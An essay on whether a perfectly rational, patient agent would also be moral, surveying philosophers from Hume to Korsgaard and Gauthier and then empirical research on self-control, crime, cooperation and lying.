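Hume set out this view in 1739, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He held that a passion can be called unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads us to choose means that will not achieve our end. It is not contrary to reason, he wrote, to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Victor may believe that the pensioners have insurance when they have none, or that his forgeries will fool an auditor when they will not. If he corrects both beliefs and still wants the money, his desire is not unreasonable on Hume's view.

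Hume also applied this to prudence. He thought that someone who knowingly prefers their own lesser good to their greater good doesn't go against reason either. By that standard, Leo makes no mistake of reason when he steals the bag if he foresees the penalty. So anyone who relies on Hume to defend Victor's indifference to the pensioners can't also say that reason requires patience. The ideal agent's patience must come from something else, such as a strong and steady concern for her own future.

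Hume explained strength of mind as the victory of calm passions over violent ones, and he counted benevolence among the calm passions. An agent who no longer flew into rages might therefore act more often from benevolence. But Hume also considered resentment a calm passion, and a calm wish for revenge can last for decades.

Parfit tried to refute this view of reason with an imaginary man who cares about his pains and pleasures on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would rather have agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day, although he knows that agony hurts just as much on a Tuesday. If this preference is irrational, then some ends are irrational even though they rest on no false belief, and Victor's might be among them.

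The argument does not carry over easily from the Tuesday man to Victor, though. When Tuesday arrives, the man cares about his agony in the normal way. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that if his preferences change at midnight, his selves on different days are in effect at war, and the earlier ones plot to make Tuesday's self suffer. He is then inconsistent over time, and we can criticise him for that without criticising his ends. Victor's indifference to the pensioners, however, can stay the same before the fraud, during it and for the rest of his life.

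In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a view like Hume's to artificial minds. His orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* replies with Parfit's example, arguing that a fully rational man would recognise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is, and that a mind vastly cleverer than any human might correct its goals in a similar way. This argument assumes that there are truths about which goals are worth having and that any sufficiently clever mind would care about them. Bostrom's definition of intelligence includes neither assumption, so the objection is stronger against a version of the thesis that uses a broader idea of rationality than against the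 one he stated.

### An ideally coherent Caligula

In 1999 Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only basic aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula makes no errors of fact or logic, and all his plans fit together. Gibbard was replying to the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who thinks that living consistently leads to morality. If such a Caligula is possible, consistency alone does not lead to morality.

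Sharon Street accepts that he is possible and concludes that he has reason to torture people. She believes that a person's reasons depend on what that person already values. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout, sets out how she gets there:

- Nobody can judge, in full awareness, that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, that flying is the only way, and that she has no reason at all to board a plane.
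- So if she judges that she must get to Rome, and flying is in fact the only way, then by her own standards she has a reason to fly, even if she doesn't know that there is no other way.
- A judgement about a person's reasons is true if it survives scrutiny by the standards of her own judgements about reasons.
- So she really does have a reason to fly.

If we replace the trip to Rome with Caligula's aim, the same reasoning implies that he has a reason to buy a whip. The handout locates the weakness in the third step. Suppose Anna judges that Ben must get to Rome, and flying is the only way. By Anna's standards Ben has a reason to fly, but Anna may be wrong about what he should do, so he may have no such reason. To treat Caligula's case differently, Street has to assume that each person's own values determine her reasons. That is a disputed claim about what people have reason to do, and we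 can't establish it just by understanding what valuing something involves.

This is a good objection to Street's conclusion about Caligula's reasons, but it doesn't show that a coherent Caligula is impossible. Moral realists, who think that some moral truths hold whatever anyone values, can accept that he is coherent and still say that he is wrong to torture anyone. They would then agree with Street that an ideal agent could be a monster. The philosopher James Lenman also wants to rule out torture for fun, but he treats Caligula as a political failure rather than a failure of reflection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) explains.

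The weaker part of Gibbard's example is its starting assumption, that someone could have a single cruel aim and no incoherence. We may be able to imagine such a person only because we haven't noticed what is incoherent about him. People once thought they could imagine squaring the circle with a ruler and compass, which is impossible. The example therefore leaves anyone who thinks that reason leads to morality with the task of finding the incoherence, but it can't prove that there is none.

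Street herself later looked for a route from reason to ethics. In 2016 she suggested that all agents face the same problem, which is that they can lose whatever they are attached to. Drawing on Buddhist thought, she proposed solving it by identifying with awareness itself, a point of view that belongs to no particular person and has nothing to lose. People who do this no longer put their own suffering before that of others. But they may also stop caring in any special way about their children or their work, and an agent like Caligula might reasonably prefer to keep his attachments and accept the risk of loss.

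### From one's own future to other people

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that reason requires concern for others in the same way as it requires concern for one's own future. Suppose a woman knows that she will be in Italy in six weeks and will then have a reason to speak Italian. Nagel thought that she has a reason to start learning it now, whether or not she currently wants to. To deny this, she would have to treat the present as more real than other times, whereas a rational person knows that it is only one time among many.

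Nagel then made a parallel argument about persons. When someone treads on Victor's foot and won't move, Victor resents it. He dislikes the pain, but he also thinks the other person has a reason to stop. The reason is that it hurts, which would be equally true if the foot were somebody else's. If Victor recognised reasons to relieve only his own pain, he would be treating himself as more real than other people, although he knows he is only one person among many. In terms of the earlier sums, Nagel thinks giving no weight to others is the same kind of failure as giving no weight to the future.

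One can resist the argument at its first stage by explaining prudence differently. The woman may learn Italian because she now wants her future to go well, and an ideal agent could be perfectly patient for that reason alone. This patience would not commit the agent to anything about other people. Nagel would answer that this explanation makes prudence depend on a desire the agent might lack, but Hume would have accepted that consequence.

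The second stage faces a more serious difficulty. Victor will be there to enjoy the result of a sacrifice he makes for his own future, but not of one he makes for the pensioners. He can also generalise without becoming altruistic, by saying that everyone has a reason to relieve their own pain and nobody has a reason to relieve anyone else's, which still treats all people as equally real. Nagel later accepted that some reasons apply to a person only because of her own relation to what is at stake.

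Parfit's work on personal identity gives Nagel some support. If Victor can ask why he should make sacrifices for other people, he can also ask why he should make them for himself in forty years, when few psychological links will remain. A defender of pure self-interest has to explain why the gap between persons matters so much and the gap between times not at all. But Victor could respond by caring less about his old age rather than more about the pensioners. Nagel's argument is strongest against people who admit that a stranger's pain matters and then ignore it when they act, and much weaker against someone who has never admitted it.

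### Would fully rational people want the same things?

Michael Smith took a different approach in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his account, a person has a reason to do something in certain circumstances if a fully rational version of her would want her to do it in those circumstances. To be fully rational, she must have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly, which includes making her desires into a unified whole. For example, someone who wants to help each of her neighbours might find that a general desire to relieve suffering explains and justifies these particular desires, and then extend it to strangers.

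Smith added that when people argue about what there is reason to do, they think they are discussing the same subject. They don't think the pensioners' losses could be a reason for Rosa but not for Victor merely because the two started with different desires. So when people talk about reasons, they assume that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If those desires included a desire not to defraud people, fraud would be contrary to reason for everyone, including Victor.

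The ideal agent who merely has a utility function falls short of Smith's standard, because she can be consistent and patient without having asked whether a more general aim would make better sense of what she wants. But asking may not help in the worst cases. If Caligula searched for a general desire to unify his wishes to hurt this senator and that slave, he would find the desire to cause suffering that he already has. Unifying desires tends to extend whichever ones dominate, so it can extend sympathy only in people who already have some.

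Smith's main evidence for convergence was that moral argument has often produced agreement among people who began far apart, as over slavery. This is encouraging, but the people in those arguments already had much in common, and some of the agreement came through war and law. Smith conceded that convergence might not happen, and on his account there would then be no reasons of the kind people argue about. He explained what would have to be true for an ideal agent to be moral, but did not show that those things are true.

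In a 2013 paper, Smith tried to establish it from what agents need. The ideal agent can carry out a plan only if her later self can still think and act, and her earlier selves have not sabotaged the plan. He argued that she must therefore want to protect these abilities and not interfere with them, and that it would be arbitrary to want this only for herself. The first part of the argument suits a patient agent well. The second part moves from oneself to others, as Nagel's argument does, and Victor can resist it in the same way.

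### Valuing one's own humanity

Korsgaard's argument, which she published in 1996 and Gibbard was answering, tries to find the missing step in the act of valuing anything at all:

- A person can step back from any desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act, so she needs some standard for deciding.
- She finds standards in her "practical identities", such as being an artist or someone's partner. These bind her only as long as she endorses them on reflection.
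- Her ends have value for her because she has reflected and chosen them. She must therefore value her own humanity, meaning her capacity to choose ends by reasoning.
- Other people have the same capacity, so she has to value their humanity too, or be incoherent.

Korsgaard concludes that a Mafioso who lives by his gang's code fails as a rational agent, because he can't justify his conduct by principles that anyone could accept. The same would be true of Victor and Caligula.

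Several philosophers deny that the condition of a thing's value must itself be valuable. A rescue is valuable only because somebody was in danger, but the danger was not valuable. Similarly, Victor's ends might have value only because he chose them, even if his capacity to choose has no value of its own. He could also accept that he must value *his* humanity and ask why this commits him to valuing anyone else's. Korsgaard answers that reasons, like the meanings of words, are public and can't belong to one person alone. But Victor may understand the pensioners' reasons, and even use them to predict what they will do, without taking them as reasons for him.

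Korsgaard also defends her conclusion by comparing agents to houses. Something that gives no shelter is no house at all, rather than a bad one, and she thinks someone who doesn't govern himself by universal principles is likewise not fully an agent. David Enoch replied in 2006 that such a person could admit without concern to being a "shmagent", who plans and acts like an agent but ignores the principles that agents must follow. This reply works here because the ideal agent we began with only had to be consistent, patient, clear and calm. If Victor has those qualities, denying that he is an agent in Korsgaard's sense doesn't help the pensioners.

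Onora O'Neill reaches similar duties from a more modest starting point. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her view, reasoning has to be something that many separate people could follow, because nothing else coordinates them in advance. They couldn't all adopt principles that undermine the agency of some of them, which rules out deceiving and coercing people. This seems right about the principles a group could share, but Victor is not proposing his principle to the group. He depends on the others' honesty and would be alarmed if they all became forgers.

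### Why a selfish agent might keep agreements

David Gauthier tried to show in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that even someone who cares only about himself has reason to accept moral limits. He compared a straightforward maximiser, who does whatever is best for him at the time, with a constrained maximiser, who keeps fair agreements even when he could gain by cheating, but only with people he expects to keep theirs.

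Suppose pairs of traders make agreements. If both keep an agreement, each gains 6, and if both cheat, each gains 3. If only one cheats, he gains 9 and the other gets nothing. Half of the traders are constrained and half are straightforward. Traders can read one another's characters fairly well but not perfectly. When two constrained traders meet, they recognise each other with probability *p* and both keep the agreement; otherwise both cheat. When a constrained trader meets a straightforward one, he wrongly trusts him with probability *q*, and otherwise both cheat. The average gains are:

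- Constrained: ½ × (6*p* + 3(1 − *p*)) + ½ × 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + 1.5*p* − 1.5*q*
- Straightforward: ½ × (9*q* + 3(1 − *q*)) + ½ × 3 = 3 + 3*q*

Constrained traders do better than cheats if the chance that they recognise each other (*p*) is more than three times the chance that they wrongly trust a cheat (*q*). If *p* is 80% and *q* is 20%, constrained traders average 3.9 and cheats 3.6. If *q* rises to 30%, cheats do better, averaging 3.9 against the constrained traders' 3.75.

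Even when a trader benefits from being disposed to cooperate, once his partner has kept his side he would gain 9 by cheating and only 6 by cooperating. Gauthier held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit and others replied that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. On their view, the trader should acquire the disposition if he can, but he has no reason to act on it once his partner has cooperated. The disagreement resembles the one over resolutions, which is about whether a good plan still gives a person a reason to follow it once she would prefer to abandon it.

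The main limit of Gauthier's argument is that it gives a constrained maximiser reason to deal fairly only with people who can offer him something and can detect a cheat. Victor has chosen pensioners who can do neither. The argument also implies that a cheat who looks honest does best of all, and an agent who never blushes or loses his temper may be unusually good at looking honest. A selfish ideal agent would probably keep more agreements than a selfish impulsive one, since lasting cooperation rewards patience, but he would keep them only as long as they were likely to benefit him.

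### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

In some cases, removing a failure would make a person act worse even though he cares about others. Jonathan Bennett discussed the best-known case in 1974. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Jim says that once he is free he will buy his wife out of slavery, and that if their children's owner won't sell them, he will get someone to steal them. This horrifies Huck, whose conscience troubles him because he believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he says white, and then blames himself for being too weak to do right.

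In 1999, Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder used the term "inverse akrasia" for cases in which a person does the right thing by acting against his judgement. Tappolet finds the same possibility in Aristotle, who reports a sophist's argument that folly combined with incontinence amounts to virtue, because the foolish man judges that he should do wrong and then fails to do it.

If Huck were not akratic but otherwise the same, he would send Jim back to slavery. Bennett compared Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who in 1943 praised SS officers for carrying out mass murder without giving way to human weakness. Himmler wanted his men to have the firmness that Huck lacked. Bennett thought that people should use their sympathies to test their principles, and revise the principles when the two keep conflicting. He did not think that people should always follow their sympathies, since a mother who pities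 her screaming child may still have to hand him over to a doctor.

Yao contrasts Huck with Mary, who has to steel herself to do what she rightly thinks is wrong, while Huck feels that he is giving in when he does the right thing. An observer who knew only how they felt would mistakenly praise Mary rather than Huck.

Arpaly and Schroeder think Huck deserves credit and was not just lucky. On their view, an action reflects well or badly on someone to the extent that its motives are part of his whole personality, whether or not he endorses them. Huck's friendship with Jim shapes everything he does on the river, while he absorbed his belief in slavery from the adults around him. This seems convincing about Huck, but the same reasoning can also count against a person. A man who believes in equality may have a contempt for his servants as deep as Huck's friendship with Jim, and his occasional cruelty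 would then reflect who he is more than his principles do.

Whether Huck would act worse as an ideal agent depends on how he became one. He could bring his actions into line with his judgement by turning Jim in, or bring his judgement into line with his feelings by rejecting slavery. Either would make him consistent. Street settles such conflicts by asking which value a person holds more strongly and more centrally, and this test would probably favour Jim. Being better informed would favour Jim too, since Huck's judgement depends on beliefs about black people that his time on the raft contradicts. But in the novel Huck neither turns Jim in nor rejects slavery. He reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest.

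### Emotions that others can rely on

Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that people can also lose by being too calm. Some emotions work as commitment devices, because they make people willing to do things that will not benefit them when the time comes. If others know this, they treat those people differently.

Suppose a customer is deciding whether to pay a carpenter in advance. If she pays and he does the work, each gains 3. If he keeps the money and disappears, he gains 5 and she loses 4. If she doesn't pay, neither gains anything. Guilt would reduce his gain from cheating by 3. Now suppose a neighbour is deciding whether to take firewood worth 2 from the same carpenter. If the carpenter sued, he would lose 3 and the neighbour would lose 6, but if he were angry enough, the satisfaction of suing would be worth 4 to him.

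| | Calm and selfish carpenter | Carpenter capable of guilt and anger |
|---|---|---|
| Once she has paid | Working is worth 3 and cheating 5, so he would cheat | Working is worth 3 and cheating 5 − 3 = 2, so he would work |
| What the customer does | Does not pay, and he gets 0 | Pays, and he gets 3 |
| Once the neighbour has taken the wood | Suing leaves him at −5 and doing nothing at −2, so he would do nothing | Suing leaves him at −5 + 4 = −1 and doing nothing at −2, so he would sue |
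| What the neighbour does | Takes the wood, and he gets −2 | Leaves the wood, and he gets 0 |

The emotional carpenter does better both times, without having to feel guilty or go to court. He does better only because the customer and the neighbour can tell what he is like. Frank thought they often can, because blushes and facial expressions are hard to fake. If they couldn't, the emotions would only cost the carpenter money.

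A carpenter who cared steadily about his customers would not need guilt. If he gives their gains and losses a weight of *w*, working is worth 3 + 3*w* to him and cheating 5 − 4*w*, so he does the work whenever *w* is above 2/7. A calm and patient carpenter may also behave well to protect his reputation, although Frank pointed out that a reputation mainly shows whether someone has been caught. Losing the capacity for guilt therefore makes only the selfish agent less trustworthy, and mostly where nobody would find out.

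Frank also connected guilt with discounting. A future penalty has little effect on Leo because β halves it, but guilt arrives at once. If stealing the bag made him feel guilty immediately, with a disutility of 2, the theft would be worth 4 − 2 − 3 = −1 to him, and he would leave the bag alone without becoming more patient. Guilt can therefore partly replace patience in an impulsive person, without helping Victor with his forgeries as patience does.

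Anger is less dependable, since it can protect a gangster's income as well as the carpenter's firewood. If shopkeepers know that the gangster would burn down a shop in a rage, even at great risk to himself, they will pay him money that a calmer gangster could not collect.

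## Do people with more self-control treat others better?

More patience would stop Leo from stealing a bag, but it would help Victor to defraud his pensioners. If most wrongs are quick and tempting like Leo's theft, people with more self-control should do less harm overall, whatever they care about. Criminologists have found this pattern many times. But the people they compare differ in what they care about as well as in their self-control, so we can't infer from this correlation what would happen if someone gained only self-control.

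### Self-control and crime

Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi made self-control a central topic in criminology with *A General Theory of Crime* (1990). They defined crime as the use of force or fraud in pursuit of self-interest, and argued that most crime takes little skill or planning and brings a quick reward. In their theory, people with low self-control take such rewards when they can because they give little weight to the later consequences. They thought that self-control depends mainly on how parents bring up their children, and that a child's level of self-control relative to other children changes little after age eight or ten.

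*It's Time* (Vazsonyi, Mikuška and Kelley, 2017) combined 99 studies of self-control and misconduct published between 2000 and 2010. The average correlation between low self-control and misconduct was 0.42 when researchers measured both at the same time, and 0.35 when they measured self-control first and misconduct later. These correlations suggest that self-control accounts for 12% to 17% of the differences in people's misconduct. The true share may be lower, because Vazsonyi and colleagues adjusted the correlations upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires, and they describe the results as upper limits. Even so, criminologists know of few traits that predict crime as well.

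Part of the link comes from how researchers measure self-control. Nearly half of the correlations measured at a single time came from a questionnaire that Harold Grasmick and colleagues published in 1993. It asks about impulsiveness and temper, but also about whether people put themselves first even if this makes things difficult for others. *The Link between Individual Personality Traits and Criminality* also lists little concern for other people's feelings among the signs of low self-control. On such a scale, Victor's indifference to the pensioners would lower his score however patient he was. The scale therefore partly measures *w*, the weight a person gives to others, which we would expect to predict crime.

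Researchers can measure self-control and morality separately. Levander and Torstensson Levander (2024), in *Self-control in criminology*, analysed a survey of 411 eighteen-year-olds from Malmö in Sweden. The answers about self-regulation fell into four groups, two to do with attention and planning and two with aggression, while the answers about morality formed a fifth.

### A thousand children in Dunedin

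The best-known long-term evidence comes from Dunedin in New Zealand, where researchers have followed 1,037 people born in 1972 and 1973. In 2011 Terrie Moffitt and colleagues reported how these people's self-control in childhood related to their lives at 32. Parents, teachers, observers and the children themselves had rated the children several times between the ages of 3 and 11 for things like acting without thinking, giving up easily, restlessness and losing their temper. The researchers combined these ratings into one score.

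*Genetics and Crime* explains that the researchers searched the New Zealand police computer system for convictions after each adult assessment, so they did not have to rely on what people admitted. The system also held Australian convictions that had been reported to New Zealand. Of the fifth of children with the least self-control, 43% had a criminal conviction by the age of 32, compared with 13% of the fifth with the most. The link remained when Moffitt and colleagues allowed for the children's intelligence and their families' social class.

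Neither of these controls measures how much a child cares about other people. Suppose, as an extreme case, that self-control has no effect on crime at all. People who care about others have a 3% chance of a conviction, and people who don't have a 53% chance. If 80% of the children with the most self-control care about others, and only 20% of those with the least do, the conviction rates are:

- Most self-control: 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 53% = 13%
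- Least self-control: 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 53% = 43%

This imaginary town has the same figures as Dunedin, yet nobody in it would commit fewer crimes by becoming more patient. Real differences in concern for others are unlikely to match differences in self-control so closely. But attentive parents may well teach a child both to wait her turn and to care when someone else gets hurt, so differences in concern for others probably explain some of the gap in crime.

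Moffitt and colleagues partly controlled for upbringing by studying about 500 pairs of British twins. The twin with less self-control at five was more likely to behave antisocially at twelve. Since both grew up in the same family, the family's income and neighbourhood can't explain the difference. But the twins could still have differed in kindness, and the ratings of self-control in these studies included aggression, which is already a way of treating other people badly.

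### Does the link hold for planned offences?

If self-control only makes people better at getting what they want, it should prevent fights more reliably than frauds. Gottfredson and Hirschi expected self-control to predict both about equally, since they thought that most fraud is also quick and easy. Vazsonyi and colleagues give separate figures for several kinds of misconduct, but the implications depend on the method of averaging. One method assumes that every study estimates the same correlation, so large studies dominate the average. The other allows the true correlation to vary between studies and weights the studies more evenly.

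| Misconduct | Number of results | Average dominated by large studies | More even average (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical violence | 25 | 0.46 | 0.43 (0.36 to 0.49) |
| Theft | 11 | 0.34 | 0.31 (0.24 to 0.37) |
| Dishonesty in study or at work | 10 | 0.30 | 0.41 (0.25 to 0.54) |

The second average is the better guide because the results differ so much between studies, as Vazsonyi and colleagues say about their data in general. By that average, low self-control predicts dishonesty about as well as it predicts violence, though the interval is wide enough that it could predict dishonesty better or worse. In their discussion, however, they stress the first average, in which dishonesty has one of the weakest links with self-control.

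These ten results are also a poor guide to Victor. Copying an answer in an exam takes seconds, and no more patience than stealing a bag. A 2006 study by Gerhard Blickle and colleagues is a better guide. They compared 76 people in German prisons for white-collar crimes with 150 working managers. The prisoners reported less self-control in their behaviour, as Gottfredson and Hirschi would predict. But after allowing for people's tendency to give flattering answers, the researchers also found that the prisoners were more conscientious. Conscientiousness includes being organised and working hard towards a goal, which is roughly what a long fraud requires.

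The comparison is weakened by the fact that everyone in the prison group had been caught. If careful fraudsters are caught less often than careless ones, studies of convicted offenders will make fraud look more impulsive than it is, and some of the 150 managers may have committed fraud without being caught. The Dunedin convictions have the same problem. So the evidence that self-control prevents crime is good for ordinary crime, where planning matters little, but weak for crimes in which self-control would most help the criminal.

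### Is generosity the impulse or the restraint?

Gottfredson and Hirschi's theory suggests that people are selfish unless something holds them back. Experiments can test this by making it harder for people to restrain themselves, for instance by hurrying them. If generosity takes restraint, hurried people should be less generous.

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported the opposite. They used a game in which four strangers each receive some money and can put any part of it into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four, so each dollar contributed is worth two dollars to the group but returns only 50 cents to the contributor. People who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than people who had to wait at least that long. The researchers suggested that cooperating usually benefits us in daily life, because we meet the same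 people again, so it becomes a habit. They suggested that people with time to think notice that nobody in this game can reward or punish them, and keep more of their money.

Twenty-one teams published their plans in advance and then repeated the experiment for the *Registered Replication Report* (2017). Among all participants, hurried people gave 0.4 percentage points less of their money than the others, compared with 8.6 points more in the original data. The original analysis had left out anyone who missed the time limit. When the *Registered Replication Report* did the same, hurried people gave 10.4 points more, not far below the original 15.3.

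That large difference can arise even if hurry changes nobody's decision. Suppose half of the players are trusting and give 80% of their money, while half are calculating and give 40%, so the average is 60%. All the trusting players decide within the ten-second limit, but only half of the calculating ones do. If we drop the slow players, the hurried group has two trusting players for every calculating one, so its average rises to 67%. Nearly everyone in the group that has to wait complies, so its average stays at 60%.

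A later analysis pooled 82 cooperation experiments with 29,315 participants, including those who had broken the time limits. Encouraging intuition raised contributions by about 2 percentage points, but this depended on six experiments that had told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. Without those six, the effect was 1 point and not statistically significant. Telling people to follow their feelings may suggest that the experimenter wants them to be kind, so it is doubtful evidence about what they do on impulse. If the effect really is 1 point, a single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting it.

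So on average, hurry seems to make people neither kinder nor meaner, but the average could hide differences between people. In *Social heuristics and social roles*, Rand, Brescoll and colleagues pooled 22 experiments with the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger who has no say. Promoting intuition increased giving among women but not among men. They suggest that others expect women to be altruistic and punish them when they aren't, so giving becomes a habit for many women. In experiments on cooperation, however, Rand found no such difference between the sexes. If the habit explanation is right, an impulse reflects what a person has learned to do, and restraining it could make her treat others either better or worse.

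Capraro (2024), in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, reviewed experiments on a wider range of behaviour and reached a less flattering view of intuition, concluding that it favours self-protection. People who act on intuition avoid being harmed, dislike getting less than others, and avoid harming others, especially when harming them would also be risky for themselves. An impulse to leave the next table's bag alone because its owner looks strong has the same result for the owner as kindness, but a different motive.

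### Tired people and lies

Psychologists have asked the same question about honesty. The Will hypothesis is that people are tempted to lie and need self-control to tell the truth, while the Grace hypothesis is that honesty comes naturally and lying takes effort.

In *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (2019), Köbis and colleagues pooled experiments on lying. Their analysis of how many people lied included 12,711 participants. When a lie harmed only something abstract, such as the experimenters' budget, pushing people towards intuition led more of them to lie, an effect large enough to raise the share of liars from 40% to about 49%. When a lie harmed a particular person, intuition made no significant difference. The researchers suggested that an impulse to be kind to the victim may cancel out the impulse to take the money.

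Many of those experiments relied on ego depletion, a theory that Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced in 1998. According to the theory, self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In a typical study of honesty, published in 2009, Nicole Mead and colleagues had people write a short essay without the letters A and N, which is hard, or without X and Z, which is easy. They then solved number puzzles, marked their own work and paid themselves for each correct answer. Those who wrote the harder essay claimed more correct answers.

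But tasks like the harder essay may not reduce self-control. A 2010 review of about 200 experiments estimated the average effect of depletion at 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large. When 23 laboratories ran the same depletion experiment on about 2,100 people in 2016, they found an effect of 0.04. A 2021 test by 36 laboratories, with about 3,500 people and procedures chosen with the help of the theory's supporters, found 0.06. Neither result differed clearly from zero. Real exhaustion, such as after a night without sleep, might still weaken self-control. But if a few minutes of awkward writing barely affects it, the 2009 study and others like it can't show what weaker self-control does to honesty. The pooled result for abstract victims also loses much of its support.

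Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, tested Köbis's explanation without using depletion. They published their plan in advance and recruited 1,151 people in China, 764 of whom gave usable results. Participants rolled a virtual die three times on their phones and reported the first number, earning one yuan per point reported. The program never gave a 6 on the first roll, so everyone could gain by lying. Half of the participants had 13 seconds for the whole task, and half had no time limit. In each half, some believed they were sharing a fixed sum of seven yuan with another participant, so a lie would cost that person money, and the others believed they were playing alone.

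| | Lie would cost another participant | No other participant affected |
|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | 31% lied | 23% lied |
| No time limit | 29% lied | 20% lied |

Hurry made no significant difference in either case. People lied slightly more when somebody else would lose by it, the reverse of what earlier studies had found, perhaps because sharing the money made the other person seem like a rival. But that difference was only just significant, and the statistical model as a whole was not, so it could easily be due to chance. The time limit was mild. People without one took only 14 seconds on average, and the hurried group felt barely more pressed than the others (2.7 against 2.4 on a five-point scale). The experiment is therefore good evidence that slight hurry doesn't make people lie more, but weak evidence about what a serious loss of self-control would do.

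Occupying people's minds has sometimes made them more honest. Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, had people report private die rolls for money while remembering strings of letters. In two of three experiments, people lied less when the strings were longer. This supports the Grace hypothesis, though people struggling to remember letters may just overlook a chance to lie.

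### When self-control helps people cheat

The results might conflict because self-control does different things for different people. Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020), in *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters but cheating in those who are honest*, tested this by scanning the brains of 40 people, mostly students, while they had repeated chances to cheat.

The participants thought they were taking part in marketing research on visual search. In each trial they saw two pictures side by side for six seconds, then said whether they had found all three differences between them. Saying yes earned them 5, 20 or 40 cents, and they did not have to point the differences out. Half of the 144 trials had only one or two differences, so anyone who claimed to have found three in those was apparently cheating. An entirely honest participant would earn about €7.50 and one who cheated at every opportunity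 about €35. None of them guessed that the study was about honesty, and afterwards the researchers paid everyone the maximum.

People cheated on 26% of their opportunities on average, but some cheated only once or twice in the whole session, and a few passed up only one or two opportunities. The researchers looked at brain regions that are active when people hold back a habitual response, chiefly the left inferior frontal gyrus. When these regions were more active on a trial, frequent cheaters were more likely to be honest and usually honest people were more likely to cheat. Speer and colleagues concluded that self-control overrides a person's "moral default", whether that is honesty or cheating. If so, the Will hypothesis would be true of cheaters and the Grace hypothesis of honest people.

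This fits the idea that self-control is neutral between good and bad ends, but there are several reasons for caution:

- Forty people is a small sample for studying differences between people. The honest ones also cheated so rarely that there was little to learn from. Half of the participants cheated on no more than about ten of their 72 opportunities.
- The researchers picked out the brain regions because activity there was related to how often people cheated, and then estimated the relationship from the same people. This tends to exaggerate it.
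- They could predict fairly well whether someone would cheat on trials that they had set aside. But the model had already learned from the same person's other trials, so it may have succeeded partly by knowing who cheats a lot.
- Some apparent cheating may have been honest error. People claimed to have found three differences on 36% of trials with two differences, but on only 16% of trials with one. Speer and colleagues think that a smaller lie is easier to tell. It is also easier to believe that one has seen a third difference after finding two.
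- Nobody changed the participants' self-control. The activity might reflect the discomfort of doing something unusual, rather than the effort that made it possible.

The same group reached the same conclusion in a later study, *Cognitive control promotes either honesty or dishonesty, depending on one's moral default* (Speer, Smidts and Boksem, 2021). The group's *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences* provides more useful evidence, from an experiment that put people under stress halfway through. With the most extreme 10% of participants left out, stress made frequent cheaters cheat much more and honest people cheat slightly less, as one would expect if stress weakens self-control. With everyone included, the effect appeared mainly among the cheaters. The theory's more surprising claim, that self-control helps honest people cheat, is harder to test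 because very honest people have almost no room to become more honest.

One result from another group fits less well. In *Cognitive control in honesty and dishonesty under different conflict scenarios*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2024) asked people which side of a square contained more red dots, and paid them in a way that tempted them to answer wrongly. When it was hard to tell which side had more, honest people took longer to answer than dishonest people and gave fewer self-serving answers. If honesty took them no effort, we might have expected them to be quicker. Li and colleagues think the honest people needed more self-control, but those people may just have been counting more carefully, as an honest person would.

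### Changing self-control without changing ends

This leaves the Dunedin question open, because hurrying someone for ten seconds is very different from growing up with little self-control. Better evidence comes from programmes that try to improve self-control. In 2017 Sara Heller and colleagues reported two randomised trials of Becoming a Man, a programme for teenage boys in poor parts of Chicago. In one exercise, a boy has thirty seconds to get a ball out of his partner's fist. Most boys try force, and the counsellor then points out that nobody asked for the ball. While the programme ran, it reduced arrests among participants by 28% to 35%, and arrests for violent crime by 45% to 50%.

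Places were offered at random, so the boys' characters beforehand can't explain the difference. The programme seems to have made them less likely to act on their first reaction, and the biggest fall was in the kind of crime where first reactions matter most. But its counsellors also talked about integrity and respect for women, so it may have changed what some of the boys wanted. The study also wasn't designed to test whether a calmer boy becomes better at fraud.

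Overall, the evidence makes it likely that more self-control would reduce impulsive harm, which is a large part of ordinary crime. It gives little reason to think that self-control makes people care more about those they might harm. To separate these two effects, an experiment would have to change people's self-control without changing their goals, and give them chances to do wrong both in ways that take patience and in ways that don't.

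Asking people to decide in advance would do this for present bias, because β then shrinks everything by the same proportion. Suppose a participant has a β of 0.75 and doesn't care about a stranger who is working on the same dull task. She can leave him 20 minutes of today's work, but she then has to do 25 extra minutes of her own next week. On the day, those 25 minutes count as less than 19, so she leaves him the work. If she has to decide a week earlier, she compares 25 with 20 and does it herself. The experimenter could also let her work 20 extra minutes today to pass 25 minutes of next week's work to the stranger. She would refuse on the day but accept a week earlier, so deciding early would spare him work in the first case and give him more in the second.

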